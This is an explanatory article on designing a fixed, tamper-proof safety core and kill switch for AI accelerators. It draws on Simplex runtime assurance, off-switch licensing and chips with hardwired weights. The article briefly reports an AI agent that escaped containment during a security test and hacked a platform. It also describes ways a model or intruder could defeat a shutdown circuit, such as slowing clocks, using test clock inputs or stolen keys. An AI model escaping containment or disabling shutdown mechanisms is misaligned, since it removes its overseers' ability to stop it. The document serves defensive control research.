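# Separating a fixed safety core from learned and updatable hardware on an AI chip

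## What is a fixed safety core, and why separate it from the rest of the chip?

A fixed safety core is a small circuit that limits what the rest of a chip may do and whose function nobody can change after manufacture. On an AI chip, the things that can change include the model's learned parameters, the software that manages the hardware and, on some chips, the logic itself. Together these form the *changeable part*, which does the useful work. The safety core does very little, perhaps only stopping the computation under some condition. It is worth having only if the changeable part cannot alter it, cut its power or route data around it.

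Suppose an AI chip needs a steady voltage on one dedicated pin to compute, and a small circuit stops the chip's computing clock once that voltage has been absent for ten milliseconds. An operator can then halt the chip by cutting the wire to that pin, whatever software is running. Whether this works in practice depends on where the designer stores the ten-millisecond limit, which clock the circuit uses to measure it, and who controls the other end of the wire.

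### The parts of an AI chip

An *accelerator* is a chip built to run or train neural networks, such as a graphics processor (GPU). A recent example is Jalapeño, which OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that it has 64 compute units. Each contains engines for multiplying matrices, for applying one operation to many numbers at once and for ordinary arithmetic, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, based on OpenAI's patents, classifies the design as a weight-stationary systolic array, a grid of multipliers that holds the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training) in place while the input data flow past.

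The weights need far more room than the multipliers have, so they are stored in *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory beside the accelerator's die (a single piece of silicon). The die itself has a smaller amount of faster memory, called SRAM, for the numbers in immediate use. Software can rewrite both kinds of memory at any time. Jalapeño has 216 GB of HBM. A model with a trillion four-bit weights takes up about 500 GB, so it needs at least three such chips, before counting working data. A safety core on one die would therefore be next to only part of the model's weights.

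Data moves between these parts over the interconnect. According to Tom's Hardware, Jalapeño has a fast internal network that carries numbers directly between compute units, and a slower general one for remote memory and links to other chips. Up to 128 chips form a local group, and each chip has 600 GB per second of network capacity.

Accelerators also have small management processors that start the chip, set its voltages and clocks, and report faults, but do none of the model's arithmetic. They run software called firmware, which vendors update occasionally. A *root of trust*, the hardware that holds cryptographic keys and checks the first code the chip runs, usually controls which firmware may start.

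### What counts as fixed

Engineers call hardware "fixed" when it is hard to change, though how hard varies. Hardwired logic is the hardest to change, because the masks that pattern the silicon determine where every transistor and wire goes, and no message to the finished chip can move them. In *mask ROM*, a type of memory made the same way, the wiring pattern permanently sets the contents. In the pin example, the designer would wire the ten-millisecond limit into the circuit, and changing it to twenty would take new masks and a new batch of chips.

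An attacker may be able to bypass a program stored in mask ROM. The processor that runs the program usually also reads and writes SRAM, and a bug can let an attacker make the processor run instructions from SRAM instead. The processor's behaviour then changes even though the ROM's contents are intact. Plain logic without a stored program doesn't have this weakness.

The manufacturer writes some settings after the silicon is finished, by blowing microscopic fuses. This lets each chip have its own key or serial number, even though all the chips are made from the same masks. Blowing a fuse is permanent, but intact fuses can still be blown. Suppose a blown fuse counts as a one and the fuses store the number ten, which is 1010 in binary. Anyone who later gains access to the programming circuit can blow the other two fuses and change the number to fifteen, or 1111. The setting is therefore not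 fixed until the manufacturer permanently disables the programming circuit.

Firmware that accepts only signed updates is weaker still. The chip stores a public key and installs new code only if it is signed with the matching private key. This blocks code from outsiders, and the main argument for it is that the vendor can still fix mistakes. But anyone who holds or steals the private key can change what the firmware does after manufacture, so signed firmware is not a safety core in the sense used here, even though it may protect a chip well.

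### What can change

Weights are data, so replacing them, or loading an *adapter* (a small set of added numbers that alters a model without rewriting its original weights), puts a different model on the same circuits. Nothing in an individual weight marks it as harmful, so a small circuit that inspected weights in transit would have little basis for detecting a harmful model.

Reconfigurable logic is riskier to place beside a safety core than an ordinary processor is. In an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a configuration file called the bitstream determines how the logic elements connect. Loading a new bitstream creates new circuits, which can do things that a program on an ordinary processor would struggle to do, such as drawing current in sharp bursts to disturb the supply voltage of neighbouring circuits.

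Firmware and settings don't change the chip's logic, but they control the conditions it runs under: clock speed, voltage, reset signals, and the tables that determine which unit may reach which memory. They can therefore be used to defeat a safety core without altering its logic. At Jalapeño's current speed of 1.7 GHz, ten milliseconds is 17 million clock ticks, which a 25-bit counter can hold. If that counter shares a clock with the compute units and firmware halves the clock speed, the same count takes twenty milliseconds. If firmware can stop the counter's clock alone, the counter never reaches its limit, and the chip keeps running after an operator cuts the wire.

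This is the basic reason for separation. A core needs its own logic, plus a clock and a power supply that the changeable part cannot adjust. Its designer has to find every *configuration path*, meaning any route by which software or a person could change the circuit's function or operating conditions after manufacture.

### Anderson's three requirements

In 1972 James P. Anderson wrote the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. He described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks whether a program is allowed to access data or another resource each time the program tries. A safety core on an AI chip must meet the same three requirements that Anderson set for this mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse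 and test completely.

The clock problem above violates the tamper-proof requirement, even though no one altered a gate. The "always invoked" requirement can also fail without anyone noticing. In the pin example, this requirement means that all 64 compute units must get their clock through the gate that the safety core controls. If one unit has a second clock input for factory testing, it can keep computing after the others stop.

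Checking data is harder for a core than gating a clock. On Jalapeño, a checker on the general network would be well placed to stop traffic to other accelerators, since that network leads to the external links, but it would miss everything the compute units exchange over the fast network.

A circuit made of a counter, a comparator and a gate is small enough for engineers to prove that it matches its specification for every possible input. A second neural network on the chip that checks the output of the main one would not meet this requirement, because nobody can yet analyse a capable network completely. A core that has to examine more data, or make finer distinctions, needs more circuitry, which makes it harder to verify. Verification can prove that the circuit waits ten milliseconds, as specified, but not that ten milliseconds is the right delay.

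### Whom separation on the chip can stop

One possible adversary is the AI model itself, or software it controls, trying to tamper with the safety core through the changeable part of the chip. This adversary can do whatever the accelerator's software can do, such as write to memory, change settings, or load firmware if it obtains the rights, but it cannot put a probe on a wire. Separation on the chip is best suited to this adversary, because software cannot alter a circuit that has no configuration path.

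In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped containment during a security test and set off a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI code (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). The attack was on software and networks, and the Reuters report mentions no interference with a chip. The incident is therefore evidence that models may try to get around restrictions, but not that they can defeat hardware.

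A remote intruder, someone who has broken into the data centre's computers from outside, uses mostly the same routes but may also have stolen credentials. The grade of fixedness matters most here, because a stolen signing key lets an intruder replace signed firmware but not hardwired logic. Separation on the die does not protect the core's surroundings. If a networked computer supplies the voltage on the pin, an intruder or a model that controls that computer can keep the voltage on.

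An owner with physical possession of the chip, laboratory tools and plenty of time can open the package, cut and rejoin wires with an ion beam, or disturb the supply voltage at a chosen instant. In the pin example, the owner only needs to solder a battery to the pin.

Proposals for governing AI through hardware treat this adversary as a serious threat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a physical attack on a single point of failure could defeat a licence-based off-switch implemented in firmware, and proposes thousands of separate checking circuits in each chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering, possibly by states, among its open challenges. Tamper-resistant packaging, redundancy and inspection help against such attackers, while distance between circuits on a die does little.

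These adversaries can overlap. A model that persuades or pays a technician to open a server gains some of an owner's powers. A safety core limits only the chip that carries it. If someone copies the weights to an accelerator without one, the core cannot limit what the model does there, however well it was built.

### Calls for safety functions in hardware

Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, argued for building safety functions into hardware in a keynote at the AI Infra Summit in September 2025. He said that much of today's safety work is in software and assumes that the hardware is secure and that operators can switch the system off. The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing* quotes him as saying that safety "has to be built into the hardware", partly because "the models are really devious". He proposed that chips include telemetry to detect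 unusual patterns of computing and memory use, and secure enclaves, which are isolated areas that run protected code.

Ho wanted kill switches in the orchestration fabric, the system that distributes work across a cluster of machines, and TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* also places them in clusters. Operators routinely reconfigure such systems. Ho's premise that software should not be the last line of defence supports a fixed safety core, but neither account describes him asking for a circuit that nobody can change.

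On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on shutting down AI systems. A 13 July draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to maintain a "technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down its system. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would not get a universal switch of its own.

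The draft doesn't require the capability to be in hardware, so a software command could satisfy it. Yet the incidents it covers include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring mechanism, and a system that subverts its own shutdown mechanism. A software switch is vulnerable to these failures if the model can reach it. The draft also excludes incidents during structured testing, though Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in a test. A circuit on the chip would work the same way in a test as in commercial service.

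The bill has not become law, and Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed a kill switch among the leading proposals but found no clear consensus on what could pass. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, had planned a separate bill that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators of both parties expected no movement on AI legislation.

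OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, is a natural place to look for what Ho described. His team designed it from February to November 2025, and he gave his keynote during that period. The June announcement by OpenAI (2026) quotes him on memory movement, networking and efficiency, but mentions no safety or shut-off function. OpenAI's longer August post, *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), describes the architecture and gives the end of 2026 as the target for first deployment, but mentions no such function either. Nor does ServeTheHome's report on the slides from the team's talk at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers. Jalapeño may still contain protective circuits, since a company wouldn't normally describe them in a launch post, but these accounts give outsiders nothing to test against Anderson's requirements.

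## What could a fixed circuit decide about a learned system?

The circuit in the pin example decides only whether to stop the clock, based on one voltage. It receives no data from the model, so the model's output cannot affect its decision. Other decisions would be more useful, but they require more information about what the model is doing, and for some, engineers cannot specify the test the circuit should apply. The table lists the main candidates, starting with those that depend least on what the model's data means.

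| Decision | What the circuit compares | Can engineers state the test exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to run | A voltage or licence with "present" or "absent" | Yes |
| Limit on time or operations | A counter with a stored limit | Yes |
| Signature check | A signed message with a stored public key | Yes |
| Bound on a physical command | A number with a minimum and a maximum | Yes |
| Switch to a backup controller | A predicted physical state with the edge of a safe region | Yes, if they can model the machine |
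| Judgement of content | Text or images with a concept such as "harmful" | No |

### Permission, limits and signatures

A limit on running time or on the number of operations needs only a counter. A compute unit that performs one operation per tick at Jalapeño's 1.7 GHz completes about 147 trillion operations a day, which a 48-bit counter can hold. Counting operations also avoids the clock problem described earlier. If firmware halves the clock speed, the chip takes twice as long to reach the limit but does no extra computation. The weakness of such a limit is that a counter cannot distinguish harmful work, such as writing malware, from harmless work, such as translating a novel.

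A digital signature lets a circuit enforce a judgement that someone else has made. As with signed firmware, the circuit checks only that the message came from the holder of the private key, using the same arithmetic whatever the message says. A regulator could therefore decide on any grounds whether a chip should run, and the circuit would only have to check the regulator's signature.

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* combines a signature check with a counter. Each of his "security blocks" works as follows:

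1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero. A small random-number circuit produces a *nonce*, a 128-bit number for a single use, and the chip sends it to an authoriser, such as a national regulator.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with its private key and returns the result, which serves as a licence.
3. The block checks the licence against a public key in mask ROM. If the signature is valid and matches the nonce, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.
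4. Each time the block performs its share of the chip's work, it subtracts one from the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing that work until a new licence arrives.

The nonce stops an owner from recording one licence and feeding it to the chip for ever. A recorded licence works only if the block produces the same 128-bit number again, and the chance of that is negligible. Switching the chip off and on doesn't help the owner either, because the allowance starts again at zero. The circuitry that carries nonces and licences in and out doesn't need to be trusted, because it cannot forge a signature. At worst it can withhold licences, and then the chip stops.

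Each block has to do something the chip cannot work without, or an owner could ignore it. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that routes data packets left or right according to the first bit of their address. Without a licence, the switch does not route the packets. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of its thousands of blocks without damaging the logic next to them.

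The signature check takes up most of the circuitry in a block. Compact circuits for the signature algorithm Petrie chose need fewer than 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate, a whole block stays under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would contain about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator. However, Petrie does not report building or simulating the circuit. The 0.5% also leaves out the extra wiring, and he warns that the blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout.

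Petrie also sketches a block without cryptography, which shows how simple a permission check can be. The manufacturer writes 10,000 secret bits into the block and gives the authoriser a copy. Each nonce selects 50 bits, and a valid licence must contain their values. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper could know half of the secret, and so about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request. Guessing the other 25 could take up to 33 million attempts, or about a year if the block accepts one attempt per second.

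In all these versions, the block can verify only that someone with the key or the secret approved. Anyone who steals the private key can license every chip that carries the matching public key, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several parties. He also proposes, as future work, licences that cover only particular weights or workloads. The chip would then have to identify what it had loaded.

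### Bounding a command

When a learned system drives a motor or a valve, its output is a number, and a fixed circuit can limit it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest form, a clamp. If commands should lie between −1 and 1, the clamp replaces a command u with max(−1, min(1, u)), so 0.4 passes unchanged and 7 becomes 1. In hardware this takes two comparators and a selector. The limit holds for any network, including one an attacker has retrained.

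Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues for building AI safety on bounds of this kind, covering a machine's speed, force and reach. Young compares them to a circuit breaker, which trips on the current regardless of the software's objective. But a clamp checks only one command at a time, so a car that stays within its steering and acceleration limits can still drive into a wall.

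A designer can also wire in a list of permitted actions. *Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems* (Sudhakar, 2026) proposes a design in which learned classifiers describe a camera image and a lookup table maps that description to one of a few pre-wired actions. On a factory inspection line, the actions might be to pass a part, reject it, call a human or halt the line. Any description missing from the table leads to a safe default. The default is needed because the table cannot cover every description. Even with two possible answers each, fifty classifiers give about 10¹⁵ combinations.

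No failure of the classifiers can then produce a fifth action. But if they mistake a cracked part for a sound one, the circuit passes it, and Sudhakar says the guarantee doesn't cover choosing the right action. The proposal is a note by an independent researcher who has not yet built a prototype. It puts the table in an FPGA, so a safety core would need the same table in hardwired logic.

Some checks need a little more context. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether a vehicle that follows a high-level command could still reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within its remaining budget. These checks still compare numbers, but someone has to supply the map. If the map is wired in at manufacture, it will not include later roadworks. Letting the operator update it would make it part of the changeable hardware.

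### Switching to a simple backup

Lui Sha, a computer scientist, developed the *Simplex architecture* to let engineers use a complex controller they cannot verify. They pair it with a simple controller they have verified, and a decision rule switches to the simple one before the complex one can do damage. According to Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, the combined system has the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

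Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a verified routine that can move items but cannot add, delete or alter them. A checker then compares each item with the next in a single pass, which takes 999,999 comparisons for a million items. If the list is out of order, or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts it instead. The final list is therefore always correctly sorted. The method works because "sorted" has an exact definition and checking it is much easier than sorting.

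A steering command has no such definition of correctness, because nobody can say which angle is right at each instant. Sha's solution is to check whether the backup controller could still rescue the machine after the command. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one.

Hobbs and colleagues make this precise. Let x be the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and let A be the set of states that break no rule. For a car heading towards a wall, A contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is therefore in A, although it is bound to crash. The useful set is S, a smaller set inside A that the machine never leaves while the backup controller is in charge.

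*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives the switching rule. Write c for the complex controller's command, b for the backup's command, and F(x, c) for the predicted state one time step after command c. Then:

**send c if F(x, c) ∈ S; otherwise send b.**

A machine that starts in S will stay there, because the circuit lets c through only if the next state is in S, and b leads from any state in S to another state in S. The proof doesn't depend on the complex controller, so engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining the controller. They still have to trust the prediction F, the sensors that measure x, and the backup.

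A car whose brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second needs v²/16 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, so at a distance of d metres from a wall it is in S if v² ≤ 16d. The car is 30 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. A circuit checks commands ten times a second, and the learned controller commands the car to speed up by 3 metres per second every second. After a tenth of a second the car would be 28.0 metres from the wall and need 25.8 metres to stop, so the circuit allows the command. The controller then issues the same command again. This time the car would end up 25.9 metres from the wall and need 26.5 metres to stop, so the circuit rejects the command and applies the brakes. The car stops 2.2 metres short of the wall.

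The circuit needs only a few adders to predict the next distance and speed, a multiplier to square the speed, and a comparator. Multiplying by 16 needs no extra hardware, because in binary it only shifts the digits four places. The braking rate, however, is fixed in the wiring. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only half that rate, the circuit brakes too late and the car hits the wall at about 49 kilometres per hour. Wiring in the wet-road rate avoids this, but then a car travelling at 20 metres per second starts braking 50 metres from the wall, even on a dry road where 25 metres would be enough.

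For most machines, S has no such simple formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe two alternatives. Engineers can calculate a region in advance, usually one that is smaller than it could be, or the system can simulate the backup manoeuvre before every command and check that it ends safely. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares methods based on backup manoeuvres, which must bring the machine into a known safe region within a set time without breaking a rule on the way. A region calculated in advance suits a fixed circuit better because the circuit only evaluates a stored formula instead of running a simulation, but it leads to more unnecessary interventions.

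### Simplex in practice

Versions of this idea have worked for years in aircraft. The Boeing 777, Sha's example, has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system took over from a person, but its switching logic doesn't depend on the unreliable controller being human.

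Engineers have also moved the verified part out of software. Sha's group planned to put the backup controller in an FPGA so that faults in the operating system could not affect it. *The System-Level Simplex Architecture* describes a process that generates the hardware code automatically, and applies it to an inverted pendulum and a heart pacemaker. In tests, the pendulum design withstood faults in both the software controller and the operating system. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) uses model checking, an automated search through a system's possible states, to verify the decision logic for an industrial case before turning it into hardware code. Such code can define a permanent circuit as well as configure an FPGA, so a Simplex decision rule in a fixed core looks feasible.

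Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested Simplex with neural networks on real machines, including a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright. A network with 769 parameters controlled the motor, with a conventional controller as a backup. The state x consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The researchers computed a table of weights P and defined the safe region as xᵀPx < 1, where xᵀPx is a weighted sum of the products of pairs of those four numbers. A monitor switched to the conventional controller when the sum reached 1, and switched back only when it fell below 0.1, to avoid rapid switching. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched controllers and the pendulum recovered.

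Computing the sum took at most 0.4 microseconds, while getting an answer from the network, including communication, took up to 3,976 microseconds, about ten thousand times as long. However, the check did not fully prove safety. Nesti and colleagues checked only the current state, without predicting the next one, so a single bad command could in principle have put the pendulum in a state it could not recover from, though this never happened in their experiments. They also sampled the edge of the safe region for wrongly included states and found none, but they note that sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

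The other machine was a small rover driving down a corridor. Its monitor capped the speed at 1.5 and then 1 metre per second as the rover neared a wall, and stopped it if it got closer still. When the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover finished the course without a collision. When they threw a cardboard box in its path, it began an emergency stop within 100 milliseconds. In both experiments the monitor and the network shared one chip, separated by a hypervisor, which is software that divides a chip's processors and memory among separate systems. The tests support the decision rule, but because software separated the two, they don't show that a hardwired core can be isolated on a chip.

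A simple safety layer can prevent collisions but also stop a car when there is no danger. In simulations for *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, made a learned driving system miss a stationary obstacle. The car hit it in all ten runs without a safety layer and in none with one. The team then moved the obstacle into the neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger. The learned system finished every run on its own, but the car with the basic safety layer finished only one in ten, because the layer had no information about lanes and kept braking to a halt.

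The team then gave the safety layer the learned system's estimate of where the lanes were, and the car finished seven runs in ten. Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using output from the system it checks. Bansal and colleagues prove that doing so preserves the original guarantee if the output is independent of the function the layer checks. The lane estimate meets this condition because a failure to spot an obstacle doesn't alter it. An output that feeds into obstacle detection does not, since one fault could then both hide the obstacle and disable the check.

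*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same over-caution by choosing among several backup controllers according to the situation, which gives the learned controller more freedom than a single backup would. Its Simplex system kept a mobile robot safe under injected faults while a controller trained by imitation drove it.

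### Where exact tests run out

Simplex works because engineers can describe a crash in numbers. A language model's output is also numbers, but they stand for pieces of text, and harm depends on what the text means and who receives it. The core could block the output as its backup, but it would have no safe region to check against, because nobody can write a formula for the set of harmless texts.

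Some questions of content have an exact test. Doran and Veljanovska (2024), in *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee*, use a neural network to recognise traffic signs but accept its "Stop" result only if a separate, deterministic check finds an octagon. The check measures the distance from the centre of the shape to its edge all the way round, which gives a curve with eight peaks for an octagon. It then converts the curve into a short string for easy comparison with a stored one. This works because regulations define the shape of a stop sign. The check can reject a false "Stop", but it cannot find a sign the network has missed.

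Harmful text has no fixed form that a circuit could recognize. A circuit could compare the model's output with a list of forbidden words, but the model could paraphrase, switch to another language or use a simple code. The list would also block harmless text, such as a chemistry teacher's safety notice. Models handle text as *tokens*, numbered fragments of words, and different models number them differently. If the list were wired into an AI chip, token 5,000 might stand for an unrelated fragment after an update, and the circuit would block the wrong text.

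Even a circuit that could read text perfectly might not be able to decide whether an answer is safe. A nurse and someone in crisis could ask the same question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller, and a correct answer would use the same words in both cases. A circuit that receives only the text cannot tell which of them is asking.

Young makes a general version of this argument using information theory. Let H(O) be the uncertainty, in bits, about whether something is harmful, and let I(O; I) be the part of that uncertainty that a written specification removes. Young claims that I(O; I) < H(O) for any concept that depends on context, so some uncertainty remains however long the specification is. For example, if harmful and harmless cases were equally common, H(O) would be one bit, and a specification that removed 0.9 bits would leave 0.1 bits.

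The data processing inequality, the standard theorem Young cites, shows only that the specification removes *no more than* H(O). The strict inequality rests on Young's premise that harm depends on facts outside the specification. The premise is plausible for "harm" in general, as the painkiller example suggests, but it doesn't rule out exact rules for narrow cases. Young announces proofs in a short project summary but doesn't set them out, so the paper is better read as a clear statement of the problem than as a settled result.

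### A frozen classifier as judge

One reply is that a definition may be unnecessary. Engineers could train a small neural network to recognise harmful output, fix its weights in the silicon and let it control the gate. Nobody could then retrain it or switch it off. An imperfect check that always runs might be more useful than a better software filter that an intruder or the model itself can disable.

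Such a classifier would be tamper-proof, and a designer could route all output through it, but it would not meet Anderson's requirement of complete analysis. Bansal and colleagues note that methods for proving properties of neural networks don't scale to the large networks in modern driving systems. These methods might work on a small classifier, but a proof also needs a statement of what the classifier should do. That statement is a formula for a braking circuit, but for harmful text it would have to be a definition, and engineers used a classifier because they didn't have one.

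Testers would therefore have to measure its error rates, and even low rates can make most alarms false when harm is rare. Suppose a chip produces a million answers a day, of which a hundred are harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It catches 95 harmful answers and misses five, but it also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. If each alarm halted the chip, it would halt about every nine seconds. A higher alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but let more harmful answers through.

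These rates would also get worse with use. An average from a test set is reliable only if future outputs resemble the test, and an attacker looks for the exceptions. According to Bansal and colleagues, changing a single pixel can drastically alter a network's output. Anyone who owned a chip with a frozen classifier could try one phrasing after another until something passed. The same phrasing would then work on every chip made from the same masks, and the manufacturer could not correct the fault in chips already sold. *GURU* (2026), a survey of assurance methods for learned components, reports that the main worry about digital control systems in nuclear plants is a fault shared by every identical copy. Plants usually guard against this by using different designs side by side, which for a frozen classifier would mean several differently trained networks on each chip.

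Letting the classifier read the large model's internal values, in addition to or instead of the finished text, would save circuitry. But these values feed into the output that the classifier is supposed to classify, and this kind of dependence breaks the guarantee in *Synergistic Simplex*. If the values misrepresented what the model was about to write, they could mislead the classifier. A classifier that read only the finished text would avoid this dependence, but it would have to do all the interpretation itself.

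A designer could also fix only the circuit that releases outputs and keep the system that judges them changeable. A classifier on a separate machine, or a human reviewer for the few outputs that matter most, would sign each acceptable output, and the safety core would release only signed output. The core's job would again be to check signatures, a function that engineers can verify completely, and the operator could retrain the classifier when it missed something. However, this would delay every answer and bring back the trust problem in Petrie's design, because anyone who can retrain the classifier, or steal its key, can approve any output.

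## Does fixing a model's weights in silicon make a safety core?

A few chip designs put a language model's weights into circuits that nobody can rewrite, to gain speed and reduce power consumption. Fixed weights may also act as a safeguard, because an intruder who controls all the firmware on such a chip still can't retrain the model or swap it for another. However, every one of these chips needs some memory that software can rewrite, and the contents of that memory affect what the model does.

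### Taalas HC1

In February 2026 the Toronto startup Taalas released HC1, a chip with one model built in, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model with 8 billion weights. An ordinary accelerator keeps copying weights from HBM to its multipliers as it generates text. HC1 has no HBM because its weights are stored in mask ROM, in the same circuits that multiply by them. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) quotes Taalas's co-founder Ljubisa Bajic as saying that a single transistor can store four bits and do the related multiplication, though he doesn't explain how.

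Taalas builds in a different model by changing two of the chip's metal layers, which carry the wiring above the transistors. The design has more than 100 layers, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas says it takes two months to turn a new set of weights into working cards. The weights are as fixed as hardwired logic after the chip is made.

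HC1 also has SRAM, which holds adapters and the *key-value cache*, the model's working memory. For each token of text, the model computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, and reads them again whenever it generates a later token. The cache has to be rewritable because every conversation fills it with different numbers. Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that customers can fine-tune the model with adapters and choose how much text it takes into account. Taalas keeps the architecture secret, and neither account gives the size of the SRAM.

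HC1 is a working chip that developers can try through a chatbot. It measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area a factory can print in one piece, and its card uses about 200 watts. Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user in its own test. Some of that speed comes from storing weights with only three or six bits each, which Bajic concedes makes the model somewhat worse than the same model on a GPU.

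AMD (2026) announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas, and completed the purchase on 17 November. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) puts the price at about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions Taalas still has to meet. AMD plans to sell systems that combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs. It has not said which future accelerators will use the technology or when they will go on sale, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

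Fixed weights would be less useful as a safeguard in a mixed system of this kind. Although the hardwired chip could run only its own model, an operator or intruder could load any model onto the GPUs beside it.

### Research designs

Three research groups have published similar designs with more technical detail, but their results come from design software and simulation, not from finished chips.

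*ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip design for phones, cars and robots. Each of the chip's main computing units has a ROM part for the model's fixed weights and an SRAM part for adapters and the key-value cache. The ROM saves space by storing information in connections. Four bits have only sixteen possible patterns, so a small circuit generates all sixteen once for each block of four addresses, and every output wire connects to the pattern it needs. This takes about a quarter as many transistors as an ordinary ROM. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights are acceptable because new training data now improves a base model only slowly. They expect updates every few years, with adapters covering new tasks in between.

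*BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses even simpler fixed weights, each −1, 0 or +1. Multiplying by such a weight means subtracting a number, skipping it or adding it, and one transistor can store two weights. A small multiplier beside the ROM handles the adapters. The design keeps part of the key-value cache on the chip and the rest in external memory.

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these designs. The design spreads GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights, over 16 chips. Each weight has four bits, so it can take one of sixteen values. Each value has its own region of the circuit, and a wire runs from every input to the region for its weight. If the inputs 3, 5 and 2 all have weight 4, the region for 4 adds them and multiplies once, (3 +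 5 + 2) × 4 = 40, where a conventional design would multiply three times. The weights exist only as the routes these wires take through four upper metal layers.

| Design | What is fixed | What can change | Reported speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 | 8 billion weights | SRAM for adapters and cache, size unpublished | 17,000 tokens/s for one user | Manufactured chip; Taalas's own speed test |
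| ROMA | 1.86 GB of ROM, 86% of the chip's memory | 304 MB of SRAM for adapters, cache and intermediate results | Up to 31,800 tokens/s (3 billion weights) or 24,100 (8 billion) | Circuit synthesis in design software |
| BitROM | All base weights | Adapters equal to 0.22–0.30% of the weights; cache | None given | Simulation of a finished layout |
| Hardwired-Neurons | Array of wired weights, 69.3% of each chip's area | 320 MB buffer on each chip; HBM | 249,960 tokens/s for 16 chips together | Layout and simulation |

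The speeds aren't directly comparable. ROMA reaches its peak only when the cache is empty, and slows to roughly 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second as the cache fills. The Hardwired-Neurons system can work on up to 216 texts at once, and at that limit it generates about 1,160 tokens per second for each.

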